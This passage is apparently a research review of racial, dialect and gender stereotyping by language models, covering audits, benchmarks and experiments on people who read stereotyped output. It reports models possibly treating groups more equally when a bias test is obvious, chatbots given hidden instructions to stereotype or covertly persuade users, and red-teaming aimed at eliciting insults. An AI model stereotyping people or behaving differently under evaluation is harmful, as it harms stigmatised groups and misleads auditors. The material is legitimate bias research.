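In the first experiment, the models read 211 short biographies and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person in each. Versions of the same biography differed only in whether the person had a typically white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab name. In the second, the models read 35 short texts, each in two versions with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African-American English (AAE).

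| Judgement | What changed | Average change in "yes" answers, in percentage points | Models that moved this way | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Black name | +1.2 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Self-disciplined | Black name | −6.0 | 18 of 19 | 7 |
| Hireable | Arab name | +7.6 | 19 of 19 | 12 |
| Professional | AAE | −77.4 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Educated | AAE | −68.8 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
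| Hireable | AAE | −30.5 | 19 of 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | AAE | −17.9 | 16 of 19 | 11 |

Eighteen of 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was small, about one extra "yes" in 80 texts. The difference was statistically significant in only one model. The agreement among models is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than 18 separate studies would be, because all the models were given the same biographies and names.

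The effects found for dialect are much larger and harder to dismiss. A model might rate African American English (AAE) as unprofessional because it has learned what many employers think, and it could rate any informal writing the same way. That explanation works less well for ratings of intelligence, which are judgements about the writer.

When judging who was hireable, the models slightly favoured Black names (by 3.1 points) but strongly penalised AAE. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid discrimination by name, which is easy to check, and may have overcorrected. An employer who tested a hiring system only with names could conclude that it favoured Black applicants, even if it rejected them for writing in AAE.

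In both experiments, models placed one group below another on traits that people value. The models didn't explain anyone's social position, since their answers were only "yes" or "no". But people use traits like "less self-disciplined" to explain why a group is poor, and a reader could easily do the same.

### Judging people by their dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) reported the first evidence that language models attach racial stereotypes to people who write in African American English (AAE), even when nobody mentions race. They adapted a 1960s method in which people hear the same speaker use two languages or dialects and judge the speaker's character each time. They gave tweets in AAE or standard English to models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which predicted what the writer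 was like.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives it favoured most included "intelligent" and "ambitious", but for writers of African American English they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". These hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. Training on human feedback had widened the gap between what the models expressed openly and what they associated with the dialect.

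Hofmann and colleagues then had the models make hypothetical decisions about speakers of African American English (AAE). The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. In imaginary first-degree murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. This supports the learning account, because an association that nobody had asked the models to make accompanied worse treatment. However, the models were not deciding real cases, and they had little information besides the dialect.

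Those models are all old now, but Törnberg's results suggest that newer ones still have the main problem. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) have begun to separate two possible causes, the race that people associate with a variety's speakers and the variety's prestige. AAE differs from standard American English in both, so they added Nigerian Pidgin, which many people dismiss as "broken English", and Nigerian Standard English, which schools and offices use.

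One study tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each written in standard American English, African American English (AAE), Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. The test measured how likely the models were to use positive or negative adjectives for the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the speaker was a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became more personal.

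Sounding Nigerian and having low prestige both seem to matter, because a penalty for the first can't explain the good result for tenants and a penalty for the second can't explain the poor result for roommates. The models ranked two varieties from the same country very differently, which fits the idea of a language ideology. But a model produced the Nigerian sentences, which two native speakers checked, and the study measured probabilities rather than housing decisions.

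A model can also favour standard English when it isn't evaluating a speaker. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all found a standard English continuation easier to predict, even when the preceding text was in AAE. Given a choice of continuations, most chose standard English more often, although Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time. A writing assistant with this tendency could gradually remove a user's dialect from their writing without marking it as an error.

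### Deciding who deserves money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, assess 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. In one task, the models divided $10,000 among several people. Lukk varied the names, to suggest different races and genders, and the reasons people gave for needing money.

Most models gave everyone the same amount when the appeals differed only in the names. Equal splits became rare when the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. One explanation is that models detect obvious bias tests and treat claimants more equally in them. The larger gap may also reflect chance, because the averages ignore which group each model favoured. Chance differences therefore don't cancel out, and the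 more varied appeals may have produced more of them.

The direction of bias also depended on the task. When the models rated one appeal at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants on a five-point scale. When they ranked several appeals together, there was no clear difference between Black and white claimants, and Asian claimants ranked slightly below white ones. An auditor who used only one task could therefore report favouritism or discrimination, depending on which task it was.

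The reason for a claimant's need affected how much they received far more than their name did. Claimants whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff after months of weak sales, received $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves, for instance by leaving a job to look for a better one. This second group received $691 more than claimants with a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking. Claimants with a stigmatised cause received $795 more if they had taken steps to change, such as starting treatment.

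The appeals supplied these reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that models invent different reasons for different groups. But it suggests how a justification could affect a decision without persuading any human reader. Suppose one program summarises Maria's appeal as "has never managed money well", when she wrote that her employer had closed. If a second program uses that summary to divide the money, she could lose hundreds of dollars. On the learning account, the summary would be an error that leads to unequal treatment, and on the justification account it would also be a false reason for her poverty. Nobody appears to have tested such a pair of programs.

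In *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2026) compared nine models on 70 two-option questions about situations with no objectively correct decision, and identified specific judgements that could result in discrimination. They aimed to separate stereotypes likely to lead to prejudice or discrimination from other stereotypes, which suits the learning account. But a stereotype that only made a group's low position look reasonable might never affect a choice between two options.

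### How models explain success and failure

Direct measurement of justification in model text is scarce. The closest large study is by Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), *Talent or Luck?*, who gave models about 140,000 prompts in which someone succeeds or fails, for example in a programming class. The models chose among four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. The score compares causes inside the person with causes outside:

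d = [p(effort) + p(ability)] − [p(difficulty) + p(luck)]

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to low effort, 0.2 to low ability, 0.2 to a hard task and 0.1 to bad luck as explanations for a woman's failure, the score d is 0.4. A positive score means that the outcome is attributed mostly to the person, which amounts to blame after a failure and credit after a success.

Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure. Their detailed results for three open models are less consistent. The models often blamed French, German and Japanese people for their own failures. They gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. When two people appeared together, two of the models leaned towards internal explanations for Black, white and Hispanic people alike. The third tended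 to attribute East Asian people's success to external causes, which is closer to the pattern the researchers describe.

The four options also leave out the explanations that matter most to the justification account, such as a school without computers or a teacher who ignored the girls. The score treats low effort and low ability as the same kind of cause, although "lazy" and "not clever enough" justify a low position in different ways. The prompts are about one person's exam or match, not about why a whole group earns less. Raj and colleagues plan to study explanations that models write freely.

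Models can give quite different answers when people ask them directly about inequality between groups. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) quotes an answer from Claude 3 Opus, an older model, that gaps in school results and careers often "reflect systemic inequities and discrimination more than essential capabilities". Models therefore don't always explain inequality by character. But Hofmann and colleagues found that a model's open statements about a group can be a poor guide to its other judgements, and users who request a story about a cleaner aren't asking for the model's views on inequality.

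Other studies measure the style of explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models justify decisions about different groups, using features such as length, sentiment, hedging and vocabulary complexity. A short, blunt explanation may well be unfair to the person who receives it, but these features would not show whether a long, polite one attributed Maria's job to her ancestry.

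*Who is feared and who is protected?* (2026) examines whether a model presents migrants as people to fear, as people who are afraid, or as people whom the text defends against a threatening portrayal. Presenting migrants as a threat can serve as a reason for keeping them out. The study covers only one model, and its closer look at context is exploratory.

Researchers could also code the reasons given in the text. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for text that appeals to law, science, history or morality to claim that a group has an inferior trait and should therefore face discrimination. The pattern separates the group, the trait, the supposed authority and the consequence, so two people coding the same text could check each part. It would probably miss sentence B about Maria, which presents her job as a good match but doesn't call for discrimination.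 Instead of requiring a call for discrimination, a looser version could cover text that explains a group's existing position by the group's nature.

With such a code, a researcher could ask models open questions about poverty or pay gaps, collect stories in which people have low-paid jobs, and count the causes the models give for each group. The researcher would need to compare groups, because a model that attributes everyone's poverty to bad choices may be unfair to poor people in general but isn't treating Maria's group differently from Emily's.

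### How often users meet such text

An audit's percentages depend on its prompts. In the school stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, Maria was the struggling student about 18% of the time when the prompt called for both a star student and a struggling one. When the prompt called for only a student who was doing well, Maria appeared in about 0.7% of stories. How often users read about a struggling Maria therefore depends on how often they ask for stories about someone who needs help, which the study did not measure. Shieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly examine people's exposure to the text.

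*StereoTales* has a similar limit. It used every characteristic equally often in every situation, which is sensible for finding associations but doesn't reflect the requests of any real group of users. Lukk likewise warns that the results can't show how models would behave in a particular charity or benefits office.

Companies that run chatbots could make better estimates from records of conversations, if they could protect users' privacy. They would need to count both how often the text appears and how many different people receive it, since one teacher might read many of the stories. The records still wouldn't show what people did with the text. A teacher might delete the story about Maria's Spanish lessons as absurd, or read it aloud to a class that includes a student named Maria.

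## Experiments on people who see stereotyped output

If a teacher reads a class the story about Maria, who has trouble writing her native language, a student called Maria may feel humiliated, and her classmates may start to expect less of her. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat these as two kinds of harm. *Experiential harm* is distress that people report. *Pragmatic harm* is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Like Chien and Danks, they include effects on thoughts and feelings as well as on conduct.

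The justification account needs evidence that stereotyped text leads some readers to see a group's low position as natural or deserved. So far, researchers have found distress and some changes in what people write, but much less change in what they believe.

### An oven that wasn't there

Wang and colleagues, who published the final version of their work at a conference in June 2025, studied image search rather than text. Their experiments concern a program that searches the photos on a phone and sometimes reports an object that isn't there, such as an oven in a picture of a woman.

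They first checked which of these mistakes people regard as stereotyped. They asked 80 Americans, half of them women, whether each of 80 everyday objects was stereotypically linked with men, women or neither. More than half of the participants saw a stereotype in 13 objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 others, including the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated mistaken keyboard labels on photos of men as evidence of stereotyping.

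The main experiment had 600 participants. Each saw a page of eight photos and imagined that it came from a search of their own phone. Five photos were correct results and three were mistakes. There were three versions of the page:

- In the *stereotype-reinforcing* version, the search was for "oven" and the three mistakes showed women.
- In the *stereotype-violating* version, the search was for "oven" and the three mistakes showed men.
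- In the *neutral* version, the photos were the same as in the first version, but the search was for "bowl". The five correct photos all contained both an oven and a bowl, so only the search word changed.

The researchers also ran the experiment with a hair dryer and a toothbrush. Afterwards, participants tagged and captioned new photos. The task was realistic because online workers like them often label training data for developers. Participants also estimated whether men or women use ovens more and who tends to be the homemaker. They rated women's warmth and competence, reported feelings such as respect and pity towards women, and answered questions about benevolent sexism. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, people who saw the stereotyped mistakes did not differ significantly from either of the other groups on any measure.

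This is good evidence that a few stereotyped labels don't cause a large, immediate change. It can't rule out a small one. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations is roughly:

n = 15.7 / d²

If the 600 people were split evenly, each group had about 200, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting for several measures increases the smallest detectable difference. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would usually have gone undetected.

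The experiment is also a better test of whether associations spread from machines to people than of whether stereotypes justify a hierarchy. A woman wrongly matched with an oven is like sentence A, "Maria was the office cleaner", because nothing on the page explains why women should do the cooking. The questions covered sexist attitudes, but none of the measures directly covered whether the division of housework is fair.

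### Distress, and who reports it

In a separate survey, Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how personally harmful different mistakes were, on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated stereotype-reinforcing mistakes 1.06 points higher than neutral ones (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.47). For men the difference was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

These ratings may partly express disapproval. People can call a mistake harmful because they think it is wrong, even if it hardly bothers them. Participants also rated harm to society, and those ratings correlated so closely with their ratings of personal harm that they may not have separated the two.

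In the next study, 300 people answered more precise questions about whether mistakes made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The study used 40 stereotyped objects and 20 neutral ones. This time both women and men reported more distress over mistakes that reinforced a stereotype than over neutral ones, by 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. But women and men reacted differently to mistakes that broke a stereotype, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a man.

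The table shows how much more distress people reported over mistakes that reinforced a stereotype than over mistakes that broke one. A negative number means people reported more distress over mistakes that broke the stereotype. The last row is approximate because it combines two of the published estimates.

| Objects | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 stereotyped objects | 0.25 | −0.34 |
| The 27 that people don't wear, such as trucks | 0.49 | −0.03 |
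| The 13 that people wear, such as lipstick | −0.20 | −0.97 |

The men reacted almost entirely to mistakes about things people wear. Detecting a truck on the wrong person made little difference to them, but detecting lipstick on a man did. Even women found that kind of mistake slightly worse than detecting lipstick on a woman.

A developer who tried only to minimise reported distress would therefore take special care never to detect lipstick on a man, which would enforce a rule about how men should look. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that developers can't rely on reported harm alone. They suggest that the men's distress may reflect "precarious manhood", the idea that men have to keep proving their masculinity, or hostility towards transgender people. If so, they argue, developers should give that distress less weight.

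These explanations are tentative, and the study didn't measure participants' views about masculinity or transgender people. Some of the men may simply have remembered being mocked. Giving their distress less weight also requires someone to decide whose feelings count, which is as contentious as deciding which hierarchies are unjust.

The conclusion doesn't depend on that explanation, though. Distress shows how people feel about an output, but a stereotype can support a hierarchy without upsetting anyone, as the idea that women are warm may have done in Jost and Kay's first experiment.

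### Searches that changed people's estimates

Other researchers have found that image searches can change beliefs, usually by a small amount. Wang and colleagues summarise several of these studies. In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson found that the proportion of women in search results for an occupation influenced people's estimates of how many women do that job. The search results accounted for about 7% of a person's opinion. On a simple reading, someone who thought women made up 40% of an occupation, and then saw results with only 10% women, would lower their estimate to about 38%.

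Metaxa and colleagues reported a similarly small effect in 2021. They set the share of women in the results at 10%, 50% or 90%, and estimates rose by roughly 5% with each step, with a lot of variation. The results had no effect on people's interest in the occupation. The average effect on how inclusive the occupation seemed was 0.146 on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.45, so it may have been zero. But women and men reacted differently.

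Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) also found an effect on beliefs, using occupations that most people know nothing about, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) studied a wide range of occupations and social roles, and measured the effects on people partly with the Implicit Association Test.

These findings are compatible with the null result for ovens. Suppose people treat their earlier experience as if it were n observations in which a share p were men, and then see k pictures in which a share q are men. A simple way to combine the two is:

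new estimate = (n × p + k × q) / (n + k)

Someone with almost no idea who makes wigs might have n = 2 and p = 0.5. Ten pictures of male wigmakers would raise their estimate of the share who are men from 50% to 92%. For someone whose experience of another job is worth 200 observations, with the same p, ten pictures of men doing that job would raise the estimate to only 52%. Most adults have seen many people use ovens, so three photos are unlikely to change their minds about who uses them.

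This suggests that stereotyped output influences people most when they know little about the group it describes. A reader who has never met anyone from Maria's country may learn a good deal about its people from a chatbot's stories. Children may be more open to influence because they know less, but these experiments don't show whether they are.

Changing an estimate is also different from accepting a hierarchy. A person who sees few women in the pictures of surgeons may conclude that few surgeons are women without thinking women are less suited to surgery.

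### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 university students write a career plan for an invented student, based on a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, some used a chatbot told to avoid gender stereotypes, and some used one with hidden instructions to recommend stereotypically male careers for men and stereotypically female careers for women.

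A program then classified each sentence as communal or agentic. A career counted as matching a stereotype if more than 60% of the people doing it in the United States were the same gender as the invented student.

| Help with the essay | Agentic sentences about a man | Agentic sentences about a woman | Careers that matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Neutral chatbot | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
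| Biased chatbot | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

The biased chatbot made essays about women less agentic and had little effect on essays about men. When asked afterwards, none of the 42 students who had used it reported noticing anything unusual. They also rated its influence on them slightly lower than users of the neutral chatbot did.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" in this way, but the experiment doesn't show that, because it measured what students wrote while the chatbot was helping them. The students may have accepted its suggestions to finish the task. When the chatbot wrote essays by itself, 74.0% of its career choices matched the stereotype, almost the same as the students' 71.4%. To find out whether the students' own views had changed, the researchers would have needed to give them another essay to write later, without help.

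The result still matters to the learning account. If a careers adviser used such a chatbot, a young woman could get worse advice even though the adviser believed no stereotype. But this chatbot had instructions to stereotype, and an ordinary one would probably have a weaker effect. In 2023, Wambsganss and colleagues found no significant gender bias in what German-speaking students wrote with an assistant's help. The assistant's suggestions showed no significant bias either, so there may have been no bias to pass on.

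The essays written without a chatbot show that people also bring stereotypes of their own. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write stories with a tool that suggested the next word. Suggestions that went against stereotypes sometimes led to more stories that did so. Most of the stories still followed stereotypes, however, so correcting the model is only a partial remedy.

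There is better evidence that writing tools can change opinions on other subjects. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which biased autocomplete suggestions moved people's attitudes on social issues towards the position the suggestions favoured, mostly without their noticing. Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment with explanations like the one in sentence B.

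### Answering stereotypes

If reading stereotypes has little immediate effect, reading replies to them may have little too. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 1,247 people in the United States. Everyone read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. One group read only about neutral topics such as hiking. In the other three groups, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype, such as "women are just bad at science". Depending on the group, the reply was a noncommittal remark, a fact that contradicted the stereotype, or a statement that anyone can have the trait. ChatGPT wrote the replies, and the researchers didn't check whether its facts were correct.

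Participants then took an Implicit Association Test that measured how strongly they linked women with family and men with careers. The four groups did not differ significantly, so seeing five blunt stereotypes unchallenged had no clear effect on these associations, and the replies had no clear overall benefit.

The researchers did report differences by age and sex. The contradicting facts seemed to reduce bias in people over 35 (p = 0.01) and increase it in younger women (p = 0.09). Several of the results they call significant have p-values of 0.08 or 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. They also made many comparisons. Comparing three groups with the neutral one in each of four combinations of age and sex takes 12 tests, and 12 independent tests have about a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there are no real effects. The evidence that replies may increase bias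 in younger women is therefore weak, though the possibility is worth testing again.

Participants rated the effectiveness of the replies at about 64 out of 100 on average, and these ratings had almost no correlation with their scores on the association test (r = −0.02). As with distress over photo labels, people's judgement of a text's effect was a poor substitute for measuring it.

One of the survey methods would be useful in future work. People may not admit to believing a stereotype, so the researchers gave participants lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half saw four harmless statements, and the other half saw the same four plus a stereotype. The difference between the two averages estimates how many people accept the stereotype. By this method, about 11% thought that men are better leaders than women, while about 42% accepted the more flattering stereotype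 that women are better caretakers than men.

### Testing models for stereotypes about oneself

The strongest signs of distress appear in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, in which 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot insult them. Many Koreans look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*. The stereotype is a clear example of a justification. It makes *jibangdae* graduates' poorer prospects look deserved because admission to a top university is supposed to depend on effort, although family income and place of residence also affect who gets in.

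Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations and negative feelings by about 1.00. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma (0.71), and their *collective self-esteem*, or regard for their own group, fell (0.47). Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants.

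The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the stereotypes from the effect of a difficult task. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating tended to have a larger rise in negative feelings. Participants were also looking for insults, which ordinary users usually aren't. But the researchers excluded seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, so the effect on the most vulnerable people could be worse.

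It matters for the justification account that participants came to think other people valued their group less, but their own opinion of the group did not fall significantly. This looks more like being reminded of prejudice than accepting it, and people who are more conscious of a stigma may be more inclined to fight it. Some participants said that taking part made them feel they were protecting others from harmful AI. But one described passively accepting the discriminatory answers instead of contesting them, and two felt for a while that belonging to the group put personal achievement out of reach. The study had only 20 participants, too few to show which reaction is more typical.

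### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. The best evidence on slower influence is about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

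Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that make people sit through persuasion probably exaggerate the danger, since users can avoid such conversations in ordinary life.

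This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change people's minds by slipping a message into everyday use. It is unclear how far the result applies to stereotypes. The chatbot argued against what people already thought, but stereotypes often match existing beliefs. Stereotypes can also appear in any story with people in it, whereas an economic policy may rarely come up. And opinions about a policy differ from beliefs about what a group of people is like.

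Even a large effect may not last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI immediately shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points. A questionnaire given right after reading can therefore greatly overstate the lasting effect.

But people who use a chatbot every week also get a fresh dose every week. Suppose each eight-week period of use adds a shift of a, and a share r of any earlier shift survives each further period. With constant use, the total approaches:

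total = a / (1 − r)

For covert argument, a = 0.034. If 15% of the shift remains after each period, the total never exceeds 0.04. If 90% remains, the total approaches 0.34, nearly as much as the open conversation, but takes more than three years to get most of the way there. These rates are only examples. The same small result after eight weeks could lead to almost nothing or to a substantial change, and researchers can't tell which without measuring how quickly the effect fades.

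### How to look for a slow effect

Wang and colleagues suspect that they found no pragmatic harm because the effects are too diffuse and slow for a laboratory experiment to detect. That may be right, but the absence of any effect would explain their results equally well. Supporters of the justification account can't treat every null result as a sign of harm that the experiment missed, because then no result could count against the account.

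Short experiments reveal little about what a lifetime of exposure to a stereotype has done, because everyone in them has already seen it thousands of times. They test only the effect of a little more exposure. Comparing people who see three more examples with people who don't is a bit like giving one extra cigarette to half of a group of lifelong smokers. These experiments also can't detect effects that work through other people, as when a belief spreads through a school because most of the students use the same chatbot.

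Wang and colleagues recommend long-term observational studies, but people choose how much they use chatbots and what they ask for, so any link with their beliefs could have another cause. A long randomised experiment would deal with that problem. It would be hard to justify exposing people to extra stereotypes for a year, but researchers could instead reduce exposure by giving some schools an ordinary chatbot and others a version that avoids attributing a group's social position to its nature.

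Assigning whole schools would capture effects that pass between students, at a cost in precision, because students at the same school resemble each other. The effective size of the sample is:

effective size = total number of people / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of people in each school and ρ measures how alike people in the same school are. With 200 schools of 500 students and a ρ of 0.02, 100,000 students provide about as much information as 9,100 unrelated people. A comparison between two equal halves could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.034 would take about three times as many schools, or fewer if the same students were asked before and after.

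Researchers running such an experiment would have to record how often students saw the stereotyped explanations, because a null result would mean little if students rarely saw them. They should ask students why some groups have worse jobs and whether that is fair, and also record real choices, such as which courses students apply for. They would also need to ask again some months after the chatbots were withdrawn, to measure how much of any difference remains.

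They should decide beforehand what size of effect would be too small to matter. If the whole confidence interval then fell below that limit, the result would be real evidence against a slow effect in those schools. Choosing the limit is partly a moral decision, because a shift of one percentage point is trivial in a class of 30 but means a million people among 100 million users.

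## One system measured under each account

Suppose a company sells an assistant that writes short stories. A tester asks it for 1,000 stories set at work, half about a character from Maria's group and half about a character from Emily's. Each prompt gives the character's name but not their job, which the assistant fills in. The company, the assistant, all the figures about them and the employment records of the company's home city are invented.

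### Counting jobs

The tester first lists the jobs that count as low-status, based on pay and surveys of how people rank occupations. Making the list before reading any stories keeps the tester from adjusting it to suit the result.

| Main character | Stories | Low-status job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's group | 500 | 240 | 48% |
| Emily's group | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The gap is 28 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of:

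1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500) = 0.056

So the assistant's true gap is probably between 22 and 34 points. If the standard is equal shares, the gap should be zero and the assistant clearly fails. If the standard is matching the city's records, and they show that 45% of workers in Maria's group and 19% in Emily's have low-status jobs, the gap should be 26 points. That is well within the margin of error, so the assistant passes. An assistant that gave 34% of each group a low-status job would pass the first standard and fail the second.

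Real models can fail both tests. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary workers with United States labour statistics. Women hold 20% of software developer jobs in those statistics, but Gemini 2.5 made 85% of its developers women, which is far from both 20% and 50%. It also made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. On average, the four models studied overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about 48 points, which implies a true share of roughly half. Data USA's *Maids & housekeeping cleaners* puts the share at 44.4% for 2024, so a tester who compares a model with employment figures also has to decide which figures to use.

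### Which standard to use

Employment figures partly reflect past discrimination. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that copying them can make inequality look natural, and that evening them out can hide it. Researchers have used both equal shares and real shares as the standard. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), an audit of job recommendations, measures how far a model is from perfect equality. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) lets developers train a model towards either standard. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) does too. It found that unmodified models matched neither standard, although their gender shares were closer to the real ones.

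Truong and colleagues offer a way to argue for a choice. They separate the harm or benefit that a system hands out (b), the traits that shouldn't affect it (s), and the factors that can justify a difference (d). A system is fair if, for any two groups s and s′ and every level of d:

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

F is the distribution of the harm or benefit. In the stories, b could be the status of the character's job, s the character's group, and d any schooling or experience that the prompt mentions. The tester's prompts mention none, so every character has the same d and the two groups should get the same spread of jobs. The rule therefore favours equal shares for open-ended fiction, but it suits other requests less well. If a teacher asks for a realistic picture of the city's hotels, giving both groups the same jobs would be misleading, and employment figures are the better standard.

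For the learning account, the tester also has to look beyond fiction. Suppose a careers office uses the same assistant to advise school leavers. The tester submits 500 pairs of student profiles that differ only in the name. The advice is the same in 415 pairs, worse for the student from Maria's group in 60, and worse for the student from Emily's group in 25. If names made no difference, the 85 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. This is the kind of unequal treatment the account requires, and it would be just as unfair if the assistant's stories matched the employment records perfectly.

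### Marking the explanations

None of these counts separates sentence A from sentence B, so somebody has to read the stories. In an appendix, Corvi and colleagues list the decisions to make in preparing guidelines for annotators:

1. Choose who or what will do the annotating, such as online workers, people with experience of the stereotypes, or another language model.
2. Decide how detailed the labels will be.
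3. Decide which hierarchies, groups and kinds of act to include.
4. Define the terms, with examples, counterexamples and borderline cases.
5. Test the guidelines, question their validity and revise them.

For the assistant, the tester limits the task to the hierarchy between the two groups. Annotators answer three yes-or-no questions about each story:

- Does any passage present one group as generally above the other? An example is "People like Maria belonged downstairs."
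- Does any passage explain a character's job by what the character's group is like? Sentence B does.
- Does the story as a whole reject that ranking or explanation?

The first two questions correspond to what Corvi and colleagues call asserting a hierarchy and justifying it. The second question covers good jobs as well as bad ones, because "managing came naturally to people like Emily" justifies the same hierarchy by implying that the people at the top are naturally suited to be there.

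The guidelines should also cover borderline cases. "Maria's mother and grandmother had been cleaners too" describes a family's history, so the answer to the second question is no. "Cleaning was in her blood" is harder because it could refer to her family or her people, so annotators should decide from the rest of the story.

Yes-or-no questions avoid one problem with FairPrism, the labelled dataset that included the example of Sally and her maths. Its annotators had to judge whether a text was "somewhat" or "very" stereotyping or demeaning. They consistently found one joke about gay people stereotyping or demeaning, but disagreed about the degree. They also disagreed about "Keep your daughters locked up!" Corvi and colleagues point out that this is a command, which FairPrism's definitions didn't clearly cover.

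### Do the annotators agree?

Two annotators read all 1,000 stories separately. Their answers to the second question are:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 60 | 20 |
| First annotator: no | 20 | 900 |

They agree on 960 stories, or 96%. But explanations of this kind are rare, and two people who each said yes to a random 8% of the stories would agree on about 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

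chance agreement = 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853

κ = (0.96 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By common rules of thumb 0.73 is good, but of the 100 stories to which at least one annotator said yes, both said yes to only 60.

The annotators discuss the 40 disputed stories and accept 20, bringing the total to 80. The explanation is not rejected in any of the 80. In 70, the supposed nature of Maria's group explains a low-status job, and in the other 10, the supposed nature of Emily's group explains a high-status one. When a character from Emily's group has a low-status job, the reason is usually that she is saving for college or has lost a better job, and it is never the supposed nature of her group.

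The assistant has more low-status jobs to explain for Maria's group, so it is fairer to compare only those jobs. Among them, it blames the group's nature in 70 of 240 cases (29%) for Maria's group and in none of 100 for Emily's. On the justification account, the target is zero for both groups rather than equal rates. If the assistant also blamed the nature of Emily's group in 29% of cases, the rates would match, but all 70 stories about Maria's group would remain.

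### Who should annotate

Some annotators should belong to Maria's group, because they are more likely to recognise an allusion that outsiders miss, such as a phrase that employers once used to turn their parents away. For much the same reason, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, recommend involving older adults in judging stories about later life. Other annotators should come from outside Maria's group, because outsiders' views also affect whether she gets a better job, and a passage that only insiders understand may influence those views less.

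The tester should report agreement within each set of annotators and between them. If the insiders agree with one another and the outsiders miss the same ten stories, the guidelines probably need more examples. Averaging the answers would hide this pattern. Insiders also need the right to stop, given the distress among the Korean students who tested a chatbot for stereotypes about themselves.

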